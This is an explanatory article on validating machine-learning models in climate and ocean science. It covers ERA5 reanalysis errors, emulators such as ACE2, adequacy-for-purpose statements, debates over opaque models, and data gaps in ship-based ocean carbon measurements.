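# Validating machine-learning models in climate and ocean science: the risks of opaque, biased or inadequate models and the expert checks that expose them

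## Learned models in climate and ocean science and how they can mislead

Machine-learning models are now widely used in weather, climate and ocean science. Forecasters use them to predict next week's weather, climate scientists use them as substitutes for large simulations that need more computing power, and oceanographers use them to fill the gaps between scattered measurements. Validating such a model means finding out whether it is good enough for a stated use. This is difficult because a model can match past data closely and still be badly wrong about a record storm, a warmer climate or a stretch of ocean where ships have taken few measurements, and its output may look just as convincing when it is wrong.

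A *learned model* gets some or all of its behaviour from fitting data. The older *physics-based model* simulates the atmosphere or ocean from physical equations. Both are in daily use, and learned models depend on physics-based ones more than these definitions suggest.

### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere or ocean into a three-dimensional grid. At each grid point it computes quantities such as temperature, wind, pressure and humidity by solving equations for fluid motion, radiation and the balance of energy (*Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*, 2025). It then advances a short step in time and repeats the calculation. Some processes are too small for the grid. A fair-weather cloud may be less than a kilometre across, while a grid box may be a hundred kilometres wide, so the model uses a *parameterisation*, a simplified formula that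 estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the average conditions there. These formulas add uncertainty to both forecasts and climate projections. A finer grid reduces the need for them, but doubling the horizontal resolution takes roughly eight times the computing power, according to *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, a 2026 UK Met Office paper by Shipway, Bain and colleagues. This is because the grid has twice as many points in each horizontal direction and the time step has to shrink as well.

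A learned model starts from examples. In supervised learning, the commonest method, each example pairs an input with the correct output, such as the state of the atmosphere at noon and its state at six in the evening. The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A *loss function* L measures how far a prediction falls from the correct answer. Sonnewald, Lguensat and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging observation, theory and numerical simulation of the ocean using Machine Learning*, write training as a search for the parameters that make the average loss over N examples as small as possible:

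θ* = arg min (1/N) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The usual search method is gradient descent. In each round, the computer finds the small change in the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest and takes a step in that direction, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − μ∇L(θₖ), where μ, the learning rate, sets the step size. Developers then test the finished model on *held-out data*, which they kept out of training. Without that test, they could not tell whether the model had captured a lasting relationship or only reproduced its training examples.

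A single score can hide the consequences of the choice of loss function. Many weather models minimise the squared error at each point on the map. If such a model predicts a sharp, intense storm slightly too far east, the loss counts the mistake twice, once where the storm is missing and once where the model wrongly put it. A weaker, blurred storm spread over both places scores better. In their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) attribute the smoothness of many learned forecasts to this effect, which helps with the broad weather pattern but can suppress extremes. Newer models that generate a range of possible outcomes avoid much of the blurring, but they still need checks on whether their winds, temperatures and rainfall are consistent with each other.

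### Reanalysis and ERA5

Most of the training examples for weather models come from a *reanalysis*, a gridded history of the weather or ocean that combines observations with a physics-based model. Weather stations, ships, balloons and satellites leave gaps in space and time. A reanalysis uses the model to fill them, spreading information from places with observations to places without and weighting each observation according to its likely error. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) calls the result "maps without gaps" (*Reanalysis*, 2026). Most of the learned weather models now available were trained on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which gives hourly conditions since 1940 on a grid of about 31 kilometres.

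ERA5 is very good, but it is still partly a model's estimate, and its quality varies by quantity. According to *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (2020), its monthly rainfall has a 77% correlation with a separate global rainfall dataset, which is better than the previous reanalysis's 67% but still some way from agreement. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* warns that some trends, mainly in the upper stratosphere and above, reflect changes in instruments rather than in the air, and that the uncertainty estimates are probably too narrow. ERA5 also has no ocean model, so it takes sea-surface temperature and sea ice from outside products. Its successor, ERA6, has an ocean component and a 14-kilometre grid. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*). Until then, anyone validating a learned weather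 model will usually be examining one trained on ERA5 and its faults.

### The main kinds of learned model

*Weather forecasting models*, such as ECMWF's AIFS, are the most mature learned models in the field. Each model takes the current state of the atmosphere, often with an earlier state, and predicts the change over the next few hours. It adds that change to the current state and uses the result as its next input. With a six-hour step, a ten-day forecast takes forty passes, and errors in the early passes carry into the later ones.

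An *emulator* imitates the step-by-step behaviour of the atmosphere, the ocean or a physics-based model using far less computation. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, emulates the atmosphere, and its developers have trained versions both on ERA5 and on the output of a climate model. Samudra emulates the ocean, predicting sea-surface height as well as temperature, salinity and currents at all depths. It advances in five-day steps, while the physics-based model it imitates uses fifteen-minute steps.

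A *hybrid model* is a physics-based model in which one or more components are learned. NeuralGCM, for example, keeps the equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere but replaces the parameterisations with neural networks. Hybrid models are attractive because the physical part constrains the learned part, but progress has been slower than many people hoped. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, attributes this to the difficulty of joining old Fortran code to new Python components, and to learned components tending to "blow up or give nonsense results" more often than the formulas they replace.

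A *reconstruction* is a complete map that a learned model produces from scattered measurements. Beucler and colleagues describe a method that turns weather-station readings into surface maps with kilometre-scale detail. The model first learns what plausible weather looks like, then generates maps that agree with the stations. Oceanographers have a greater need for such methods, but they also have less data to check the results against. Sonnewald and colleagues point out that most ocean observations are sparse and confined to the surface, and that few records run beyond several decades.

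*Classifiers* of satellite images sort each image, or each patch of one, into categories fixed in advance, such as sea ice or open water, usually by giving a probability for each category. An expert can often check a sample of the results by eye, so they are easier to validate than a map of the deep ocean.

### What learned models offer, and who uses them

Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2 runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. SamudrACE, which joins ACE2 to Samudra, simulates about 1,500 years in a day on a single graphics processor. This speed makes it practical to run a large *ensemble*, a set of many simulations with slightly different starting points or settings. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) write in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based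 Earth System Models* that large ensembles let researchers estimate uncertainty better, separate climate change from natural fluctuation more clearly, and study rare and damaging events that a handful of simulations would miss.

Learned models have also improved forecast skill. FuXi-S2S, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead, extended useful prediction of the Madden–Julian Oscillation from about 30 days to 36. This oscillation is a pulse of tropical cloud and rain that travels eastward and affects weather far away.

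Much of the speed advantage of learned models comes from computing less. When Beucler and colleagues compared them with physics-based models running on similar processors, the learned models' longer time steps accounted for most of the difference in speed. The comparison excluded the resources used to train the models and produce their training data. Using fewer variables and vertical levels also saves time. These are legitimate choices, but users should find out what a model leaves out before relying on it.

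Weather forecasters already use learned models, but uptake elsewhere is patchier. Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, interviewed ten researchers for the climate news site Carbon Brief in October 2026 about uses ranging from weather forecasting to changes in the energy grid. William Collins of the University of East Anglia said that ECMWF now issues forecasts from its learned system alongside those from its traditional one, and that learned systems compete with the best physics-based forecasts in the world. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, examined the 60 papers that had cited the original ACE2 publication by mid-June 2026 and found only two that had put the emulator to practical use. Weather agencies therefore already have to deal with faults in the learned models they use, while most climate emulators can still be checked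 for faults before they enter practical use.

### Opaque, biased and inadequate

Critics of learned models often run several complaints together. They need separating, because each calls for a different check and a different remedy.

A model is *opaque*, or a black box, if people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it gets them from its inputs. A neural network with millions of fitted parameters is opaque even to the people who built it. An opaque model can still be useful. For example, a network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature at an airport might be accurate in every season and sufficient for the crew that schedules de-icing. But opacity removes one way of finding errors, because a reviewer cannot inspect the network to see whether a correct forecast rests on a physical relationship or on a coincidence in the training data.

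A model is *biased* if its errors lean in one direction for some places, seasons or conditions rather than scattering evenly around the truth. Learned forecasting models tend to get the strength of tropical cyclones wrong, in line with errors in ERA5's own cyclones. In forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023, Beucler and colleagues found broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but poor estimates of intensity. A small additional model recovered much of the missing skill for wind speed and central pressure, so this weakness could be corrected once people knew about it. A model can be biased without being a black box. A one-line formula that estimates sea temperature from latitude and runs half a degree warm every winter is biased, but anyone can read it, and it is still accurate enough to tell tropical water from polar water.

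Whether a model is *inadequate* depends on its intended use. Schmidt and colleagues adopt a principle from the philosophy of science, *adequacy for purpose*, which judges a model by its suitability for a particular task and context. They give the example of emulators whose daily output may be too coarse for forecasting wind power. A short, readable formula that gives each day's average wind without systematic error is neither opaque nor biased, but it is of little help to a grid operator who must balance supply hour by hour. Adequacy has to be judged narrowly, since a model used for the Saola forecasts could be adequate for deciding which stretch of coast to watch but not how strong a wind the buildings there must withstand.

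### Why climate is a harder test than weather

A forecast for Thursday can be checked against Thursday's observations. Over a year, a forecasting centre accumulates hundreds of such tests in all seasons, so forecasters find out fairly soon if a model does badly in some region. Doug McNeall, who leads the science of data-driven climate modelling at the Met Office, told Tandon that learned weather models grew up on short timescales, with plentiful observations and quick, rigorous evaluation, whereas climate projections concern conditions outside the observed record. Collins said more bluntly that climate "represents a future for which we do not have data".

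More years of past data would not solve the problem. A projection has to get the *forced response* right, which is the change in climate caused by an outside influence such as rising carbon dioxide, as opposed to natural fluctuation. The historical record contains one example, in which carbon dioxide, other pollutants and temperature all changed together, so a model fitted to it may attribute the effect of one to another. Gavin gives a simpler case. Weather usually stays much as it was a few hours earlier, so a model trained on ERA5 will rely heavily on persistence. If an experiment suddenly raises the ocean temperature, the model may hold the air near its previous temperature where a physics-based model would warm it. This error would not show up in the model's short-range forecasts. In AIMIP, an organised comparison of learned atmosphere models, the models' responses diverged when the experimenters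 warmed the ocean uniformly.

Physics-based models face the same absence of future observations, and they give different estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide brings. The case for trusting them more is that they apply physical laws that will hold in 2100 as they do now, although Ullrich and colleagues concede that most such models explicitly conserve little beyond mass and, with tuning, energy. They argue that if a learned model does not have those laws built in, its developers must show that it obeys them anyway and gets "the right answer for the right reasons".

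Developers of an emulator can also test it by running the original physics-based model under new conditions and comparing the results. McNeall favours emulating a physics-based model over learning from observations alone. But even a perfect match shows only that the emulator reproduces the original model, whose own response may be wrong.

### Two kinds of harm

The first harm is a wrong scientific conclusion that later work builds on. Indiana University's *AI/ML for Climate Modeling* says that careless use of machine learning can produce "precise, confident garbage". A reconstruction supplies a value for every cell of its grid, and a scientist who downloads it may have no easy way to tell which regions were measured and which were filled in. Maps of the ocean's carbon uptake are an important case. Suppose a filled region shows a trend that the learned model created. One team publishes an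 explanation of the trend, another adjusts a physics-based model to reproduce it, and a third trains a new learned model on the same map. The three results then appear to confirm one another, although they all depend on the same error. An error in a widely used dataset can affect many studies. *The ERA6 Reanalysis* (Bell, 2025) reports more than 20,000 citations of the ERA5 dataset and more than 200,000 users.

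The second harm is a wrong warning, budget or plan. When Storm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second, but ERA5 gives 32.7, according to Hersbach and colleagues. The wind's force on a wall or roof rises with the square of its speed, so an engineer who used the lower figure would underestimate the load by about a third. A learned model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would repeat the error and still score very well against ERA5. Learned models can also mislead longer-term planning. They can add, with little computation, the local detail that public bodies need and global climate models do not provide, but Beucler and colleagues report that models trained only on past conditions can underestimate future change. A town that sized its storm drains from such output could build them too small and might not find out until the streets flooded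 decades later.

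## Stating what the model is for and how much opacity that use allows

Validation begins with a written statement of what the model is for, including the decision or question it will serve, the quantity it must supply, how large an error the user can tolerate, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Without this statement, reviewers tend to rely on whatever score the developers published, which may have little to do with how the model will be used. The statement also helps settle whether a black box is acceptable, because users can check a model's answers directly in some uses but not in others.

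### Adequacy for purpose

Scientists have long judged models by their fitness for a job, and Wendy Parker (2020) defined this more precisely in *Model Evaluation*. A model is adequate for a purpose *in an instance* if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and *in a context of use* if using it in that kind of situation is very likely to achieve it. One lucky forecast is enough for adequacy in an instance, but a validator usually has to establish adequacy in a context of use, which takes a run of successes.

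Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. It is meant to predict whether the surge at certain places on the US coast will pass set danger levels within 48 hours. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center are to use it following their usual procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's. If the purpose or any of these conditions changes, earlier evidence that the model works may no longer apply. In Parker's account, a model has to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and goal together. For instance, a simplification in a weather model might amplify the errors forecasters commonly make in estimating the starting conditions, and the same model might succeed if they estimated those conditions another way. So when developers report that an emulator scored well, a reviewer should ask who ran it, from what starting data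 and for what purpose.

Climate scientists already distinguish between uses of a model. Some models in CMIP6, the sixth round of the international climate model comparison, pointed to much more warming than decades of earlier research had. A conference paper, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, reports that scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

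The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding, because it is hard to show that a climate model will predict long-term change to within a stated margin. He proposes that evaluators ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. So when the evidence does not support the claim that a model predicts the change in heavy rainfall to within 10%, validators may still be able to claim that the model shows changes a planner should not rule out.

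Developers often should not write the statement alone. Acquaviva, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in climate AI*, point out that people who release a dataset usually cannot control who uses it or how, and urge them to document the uses they consider wrong as well as those they intended. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good evaluative tool when one group generates the data and another uses them. The same separation exists when a planner downloads an emulator that a laboratory built. The statement therefore needs both the planner's knowledge of the decision and the laboratory's knowledge of the model.

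### One emulator, three uses

A hypothetical emulator of the global atmosphere, trained on ERA5, needs sea-surface temperature as an input. A river authority wants to use the emulator's rainfall output for three jobs in one catchment.

The reservoir operators want a ten-day forecast, so that they can lower the water level before a flood. Suppose that lowering it needlessly wastes €400,000 of water and power, while failing to lower it before a flood causes €4 million of damage that they could have prevented. If C is the cost of acting and L the avoidable loss, acting pays when the probability p of a flood satisfies

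p > C/L = 0.4/4 = 10%

The operators therefore need trustworthy probabilities around 10%. A model that does well on ordinary days but gives 3% when the true chance is 12% would not meet that need. They can check the emulator's probabilities by what Parker calls direct testing, in which they run it as they would in service on past dates that the developers kept out of training, and count its successes. If it passes, they can use it without knowing how it works, and errors that reliably cancel each other do no harm in this use.

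The authority's planners want to know how much heavier the worst daily rainfall will be in the 2060s, so that they can size new culverts. If the culverts are too small, streets will flood, and if they are too large, the authority will waste money. Nobody can test the emulator's answer before the builders start work, so the planners need indirect evidence. Good ten-day forecasts provide little of it. A more useful check is how the emulator responds to warming in cases where theory or a physics-based model supplies an answer.

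Parker describes a similar problem in the Rhine delta, where Haasnoot and colleagues needed a fast model to rank water policies to the end of the century. They checked whether the model correctly placed the water levels of key lakes above or below the thresholds for significant damage in past years. They also changed the dikes in the model and checked that experts and stakeholders found the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. The team then judged the model fit for purpose without explaining why these checks were enough together, an omission Parker says is common. A purpose statement guards against this omission by setting the tests and the pass marks beforehand.

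The authority's hydrologists suspect that warm water offshore causes the catchment's wettest winters. They could test this by warming the sea surface in the emulator to see whether rainfall rises. But if the same winds brought both the warm water and the rain in the ERA5 record, the emulator could have learned that correlation, and the experiment would then seem to confirm a cause that does not exist. Parker allows a purpose to include the requirement that the model succeed because it accounts for the main causes. Cancelling errors that are harmless to the reservoir operators could ruin this experiment. Ullrich and colleagues see learned models as a fast way to try out ideas before running a physics-based model, but call their role in "what if" science unclear.

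Sometimes a model's design is enough to rule out a use. An emulator that takes sea-surface temperature as given cannot show how the ocean would respond to a change in the winds, however well it forecasts rain.

### Whether opacity prevents understanding

The hydrologists' experiment raises a wider dispute. Many scientists and philosophers suspect that black-box models can predict but not explain, and that scientists therefore give up understanding as they come to rely on them.

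Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, trace the problem to how each field defines success. In machine learning, they argue, only the data exist, and a model is good if it predicts held-out data, whatever its internal numbers mean. Natural scientists mostly care about things they cannot observe directly, such as forces and energies, and they expect a theory to fit with others that are already well supported. The discovery that the universe is expanding mattered because it revealed something new about the universe's age and evolution and confirmed a prediction of general relativity, rather than because it let astronomers predict the redshifts of newly observed galaxies. Hogg and Villar give the causes of variations in the jet stream as a typical question for natural science. An emulator could forecast the jet stream perfectly without answering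 that question. They set aside engineering questions, where machine learning can obviously help, and the reservoir forecast is closer to engineering.

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, denies that opacity is the main obstacle. A scientist can use a climate model without knowing which of several routines calculates a factorial inside it. What limits understanding, she argues, is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

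- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Another predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests that it relied partly on doctors' past decisions to order tests. The link to the causes of disease is weaker.
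- The last guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and scored 91% for men and 83% for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its makers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it used cues such as grooming, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

The comparison gives good reason to think that the link matters. It does not show that opacity is harmless, because Sullivan has no transparent network to compare with the opaque ones. She also grants that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs would understand little, and she relies on tools such as attribution maps to provide the rest of the understanding.

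Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much learned models explain. In Jensen's view, the models are well grounded in data but lack the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find. The hydrologists, for example, could confirm from decades of records that warm water and heavy rain go together and still not know why.

Sullivan's argument is also harder to apply to climate projections than to medicine. A doctor can check a model's classification of a suspicious mole with a biopsy, but nobody can yet observe the climate of 2080, so some of the evidence for the link between the model and the climate has to come from examining the model itself. Opacity makes that harder. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that more harmful errors call for stricter outside validation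 and more transparency. A purpose statement should therefore state both how harmful a mistake would be and how much opacity the use allows.

### Two arguments from climate science

Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), in *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, judge how well a climate model provides understanding by, roughly, how correctly it represents the processes (representational accuracy), how far into them it goes (representational depth) and how easily a scientist can reason with it (graspability). They think a learned model can be useful provided that scientists can argue from its agreement with background knowledge that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and can simplify it enough to grasp it.

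A small hypothetical network that predicts low cloud over the ocean could meet both conditions. It uses six inputs, including sea-surface temperature and the stability of the air. Its predicted cloud cover rises with stability, which matches what meteorologists know: a layer of warm air over cool, moist air traps moisture and favours low cloud. Its accuracy barely falls when the developers remove three of the inputs, and a scientist could then plot the remaining relationships and examine which one dominates in each region.

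CBRAIN, an early learned climate component, does less well. *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning* (Jebeile, Lam and Räz, 2020) examines it in detail. To build CBRAIN, Gentine and colleagues (2018) took SPCAM, a global atmosphere model with a small cloud simulation inside each of its more than 8,000 grid columns, and replaced those simulations with neural networks. They ran SPCAM for two years on an imaginary planet covered in water, trained the networks on the first year and tested them on the second. CBRAIN agreed closely with SPCAM and ran ten times faster. But the networks did not conserve energy or moisture, which Gentine and colleagues thought tolerable in a weather forecast but not in climate prediction. The test also could not show whether the networks would work over land.

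Jebeile and colleagues compare CBRAIN with a much more familiar method. Switzerland's CH2018 climate scenarios use *quantile mapping* to correct regional climate models towards local measurements:

x′ = F_obs⁻¹( F_mod(x) )

Here x is the model's temperature for a day, and F_mod and F_obs give the fraction of days between 1981 and 2010 that were at or below each temperature in the model and at the weather station. If a simulated day is warmer than 90% of the model's days in that period, the method replaces its temperature with the one that was warmer than 90% of the station's. It then applies the same correction to the model's future temperatures.

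| Criterion of understanding | Quantile mapping in CH2018 | Neural networks in CBRAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility: can users anticipate the model's behaviour? | Reduced, because some responses may be statistical artefacts | Probably reduced; small input changes can cause large errors in such networks |
| Representational accuracy: does it capture the processes? | Generally no gain; the correction leaves out local physics | Lower than in SPCAM |
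| Empirical accuracy: does it match observations? | Better, because the method pulls results towards measurements | Close to SPCAM in the test, and affordable for longer runs |
| Physical consistency: does it respect known laws? | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Domain of validity: do users know where it stops working? | Very hard to define as the climate changes | Very hard to define, and probably narrower than SPCAM's |

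They conclude that neural networks differ from ordinary statistical methods in degree rather than in kind. The Alpine results support this. Quantile mapping in CH2018 tends to exaggerate warming along the Alpine ridge and reduce it in the valleys, and the CH2018 report finds no straightforward physical explanation. Such a distortion can arise when a model's temperatures vary less than the station's. If they vary only four-fifths as much, the correction increases every difference by a quarter, and 2°C of warming becomes 2.5°C. A planner who accepted quantile mapping because it was familiar and rejected CBRAIN because it was a neural network would be applying a double standard.

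The difference in degree still matters, because a reviewer can plot a quantile map as a curve and see where it stretches the data. CBRAIN has no comparable plot, and its developers did not vary its inputs to explore its behaviour. They could have tested it further, since SPCAM can generate data for other conditions, including a planet with continents.

### Physics-based models are also opaque and tuned

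Physics-based models are not transparent either. Jebeile and colleagues point out that scientists often cannot predict what a complex climate model will do without running it. They may also struggle to trace its success or failure to any one part, because errors in one part can offset errors in another. Developers also tune these models by adjusting uncertain parameters until the output agrees better with observations. A good match with past observations is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for physics-based and machine-learning models alike.

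Ullrich and colleagues note that the physical laws of conservation of mass and energy put no useful limit on *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It results from many interacting processes, including clouds, which the models represent with approximate formulas.

Rejecting learned models simply for being opaque would mean rejecting most climate models too. Physics-based models still have an important advantage, because their parts stand for known processes. A scientist can switch off the formula for shallow cloud and know what has changed, but switching off a few hundred of a network's parameters usually doesn't correspond to removing a known process. Conservation laws are also easier to check in SPCAM than in CBRAIN. For either kind of model, a reviewer should ask which observations the developers used to fit or tune it, and whether the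 tests used different ones.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can exploit the limits of human thinking, so that scientists believe they understand more than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* summarises the three illusions. In the illusion of depth, people mistake the knowledge in a tool for their own. The river authority's hydrologists might run a hundred experiments in an afternoon and come to feel that they understood the region's rainfall because they got an answer every time. In the illusion of breadth, researchers drift towards the questions a tool can handle and forget the rest. A group whose emulator has no sea ice may gradually stop asking about sea ice. In the illusion of objectivity, people believe that a tool has no point of view, although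 its developers chose its data and loss function.

Messeri and Crockett add that these illusions make it harder for scientists to notice a monoculture forming. One could be forming among learned weather models, since most of them are trained on ERA5. Messeri and Crockett based their warning on a reading of about 100 papers, books and other works, according to HealthExec's *3 'illusions,' 3 'visions' that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. That is enough to identify a risk, but not to estimate how often it affects climate scientists.

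Hogg and Villar argue more specifically that emulators of physical simulations amplify confirmation bias. This could happen if scientists rerun a case with the physics-based model only when the emulator gives a surprising result. Errors that agree with their expectations would then go unnoticed. One safeguard is to choose some emulator runs at random, before anyone has seen the results, and repeat them with the physics-based model.

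They also warn that when scientists combine many values filled in by a learned model, the resulting analysis can take on biases that are hard to correct. A reconstruction may therefore be adequate for looking up the temperature at one place but inadequate for calculating the trend of a whole ocean basin, and its purpose statement should specify which use it covers.

### A worked purpose statement

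The statement for the river authority's ten-day forecasts might read as follows. The figures are invented, but a reviewer could check a model against each one.

> Duty hydrologists will use the emulator every morning from October to March to estimate the probability that more than 80 mm of rain will fall on the upper catchment in any three consecutive days of the next ten. They will run 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, based on the national weather service's analysis, and lower the reservoir if the probability reaches 10%. Lowering it needlessly costs about €400,000, while failing to lower it before a flood costs about €4 million. The authority will accept the emulator if it passes three tests on the years 2001 to 2020, which the developers kept out of training: (1) when it forecasts a probability of 8% to 12%, heavy rain follows in 6% to 15% of cases; (2) its forecast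 probability reaches 10% at least three days before 17 out of every 20 heavy-rain events; and (3) acting on its forecasts would have cost less in total than acting on those of the physics-based model now in use. The authority accepts that nobody can trace how the emulator reaches a forecast, because hydrologists can check the forecasts against measured rainfall. The developers must still list its inputs and training data and let reviewers run it with altered inputs. This statement does not cover the design of culverts, rainfall in future decades or research into the causes of wet winters. If the sea offshore is warmer than in any winter in the training data, the duty hydrologist will use the physics-based forecast instead. The authority will repeat the tests if the developers retrain the emulator or the weather service changes its analysis.

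## Checking the training data for gaps and inherited errors

The river authority's purpose statement requires the developers to list their training data, which a reviewer then has to check for faults. A learned model picks up any regularity in its examples, including those created by where people placed their instruments, when they replaced them and how they labelled their observations. Held-out data from the same source usually have the same faults, so a good test score is little reassurance.

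### How bias enters the data

*Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences* (McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues, 2024) groups bias into four categories that roughly follow the life of a model. *Systemic and structural bias* comes from the society and institutions that collect the data. *Human bias* comes from the mental shortcuts of developers and users. *Data bias* lies in the dataset, and *statistical and computational bias* arises when developers fit and evaluate the model.

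The categories interact. Suppose a weather service put very few rain gauges in a mountain district, which is a structural bias. The rainfall record then has a gap there, which is a data bias. A developer who has seen only the finished dataset assumes it is complete and averages the model's error over all the gauges. Because the district has so few gauges, it hardly affects the average, and the model could be badly wrong there without anyone noticing.

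Changes in instruments are a common structural problem in training data. Counts of tropical cyclones are much less certain for the years before satellites, and estimates of cyclone strength shifted as satellite images became sharper and aircraft carried better instruments. A model trained on the whole record could learn a trend towards stronger cyclones that is partly due to better measurement.

Human labels reflect the habits of the people who made them. McGovern and colleagues found that forecasters in the US National Weather Service have declared the formation of tropical cyclones more often in daylight, probably because they use visible-light satellite images, which are unavailable at night, to spot a closed circulation near the surface. The researchers know of no rule requiring forecasters to wait for morning. A classifier trained on these declarations would partly learn the daytime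 bias, and would still do well on held-out declarations because they contain the same bias. This might not matter for counting cyclones per season, but it would matter to a coastal authority that wanted the earliest possible warning.

Some data are missing because institutions deleted them. Weather services, for example, used to discard old forecasts to save storage, so developers cannot train models on them or use them to measure how forecasts have changed.

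### Errors inherited from ERA5

ERA5 is the most important source of inherited errors, because most learned weather models are trained on it and tested against it. McGovern and colleagues use ERA5 in much of their own work and call it outstanding. They also observe that developers who work without domain scientists often do not know its limitations, treat it as the single source of truth and become overconfident about their models.

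Simple arithmetic explains the overconfidence. Let T be the true value, e the error in ERA5 and d the difference between the learned model and ERA5. Then

ERA5 = T + e

model = T + e + d

A test against ERA5 measures only the difference between the model and ERA5, but the model's actual error is that difference plus ERA5's own error. For the strongest gust of Storm Egon, ERA5 gives 32.7 metres per second, which is 7.9 below the observed 40.6. A model that predicted 40.0 would be only 0.6 away from the observation, but its error in a test against ERA5 would be 7.3. Training on ERA5 therefore passes on its error and also penalises a model for correcting it.

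The size of e depends on the quantity, place and period. ERA5 has weaknesses in its rainfall, cyclone strength and high-altitude trends. ECMWF also found that it was too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and reran those years as a separate dataset, ERA5.1. A reviewer of a rainfall model can ignore most faults in the upper stratosphere. The useful check for the river authority is to compare ERA5's rainfall with its own rain gauges, preferably ones whose readings did not go into ERA5, because a reanalysis tends to agree with observations it already includes.

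### Where instruments are few

Instruments are scarcest in poorer countries and remote oceans. McGovern and colleagues report relatively little investment in radar and rainfall measurement in the global south. Weather services need such measurements to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, from which they start each forecast. ECMWF's performance charts show that its forecasts have historically stayed useful for longer in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and that the gap narrowed only relatively recently. McGovern and colleagues also cite 2011 research by Anbarci and others that found more accurate forecasts in places with higher average household incomes.

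Neither comparison isolates the effect of missing instruments, because the hemispheres differ in much besides their measurements, and so do rich and poor places. But missing instruments could plausibly make a model less accurate, even within a rich country. In *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021), McGovern's group showed that many counties in the southeastern United States lack good radar coverage near the ground. A tornado model trained on the national radar network could be highly accurate overall and still miss tornadoes there.

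Sparse measurements also make a model harder to test, because where a country has few gauges, reviewers have few observations for catching mistakes, just as developers have few examples for training. To measure the resulting errors properly, researchers need to know the true values everywhere, including where nobody took a measurement. Oceanographers have used computer simulations, in which every value is known, to check their maps of the ocean's carbon uptake.

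### How ship measurements become a map of carbon uptake

The ocean absorbs around 30% of the carbon dioxide that human activities release, according to WMO's *Small Changes Could Mean Big Gains for Ocean Carbon Sink Estimates* (2026). To estimate the uptake, oceanographers need the *partial pressure of carbon dioxide* at the sea surface, or pCO2. This is the pressure that carbon dioxide would exert in air that had come into balance with the water. They measure it in microatmospheres (µatm), millionths of normal atmospheric pressure. Where pCO2 is lower in the water than in the air above, carbon dioxide enters the ocean. Heimdal, McKinley and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing improvements in global ocean pCO2 machine learning reconstructions*, calculate the flow F as

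F = k · s · (pCO2,sea − pCO2,air) · (1 − ice)

where k describes how fast the gas crosses the surface and depends heavily on the wind, s is the solubility of carbon dioxide in seawater, and ice is the fraction of the surface under sea ice. A negative F means uptake.

Both pressures in brackets are around 400 µatm today, but their average difference over the whole ocean is only 5 to 8 µatm. A map that is wrong by 1 µatm everywhere would look excellent by most standards, yet it would change the estimated uptake by roughly an eighth to a fifth.

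Satellites cannot measure pCO2 directly. Research vessels, commercial ships, moorings and a few robotic craft measure it in the water, and the Surface Ocean CO2 Atlas (SOCAT) collects the results. SOCAT holds more than 33 million measurements, but they cover only a small part of the ocean. When Heimdal and colleagues divided the open ocean into cells of one degree by one degree for every month from 1982 to 2016, SOCAT had data for 262,204 of the 17.3 million cells, or 1.5%. Most of the data come from the northern hemisphere, where commercial shipping is dense. The Southern Ocean absorbs about 40% of the human-made carbon dioxide that enters the sea, but it has few shipping routes and is dangerous for ships in winter. Deep mixing in winter brings carbon-rich water to the surface, so a record made mainly in summer lacks many of the high values.

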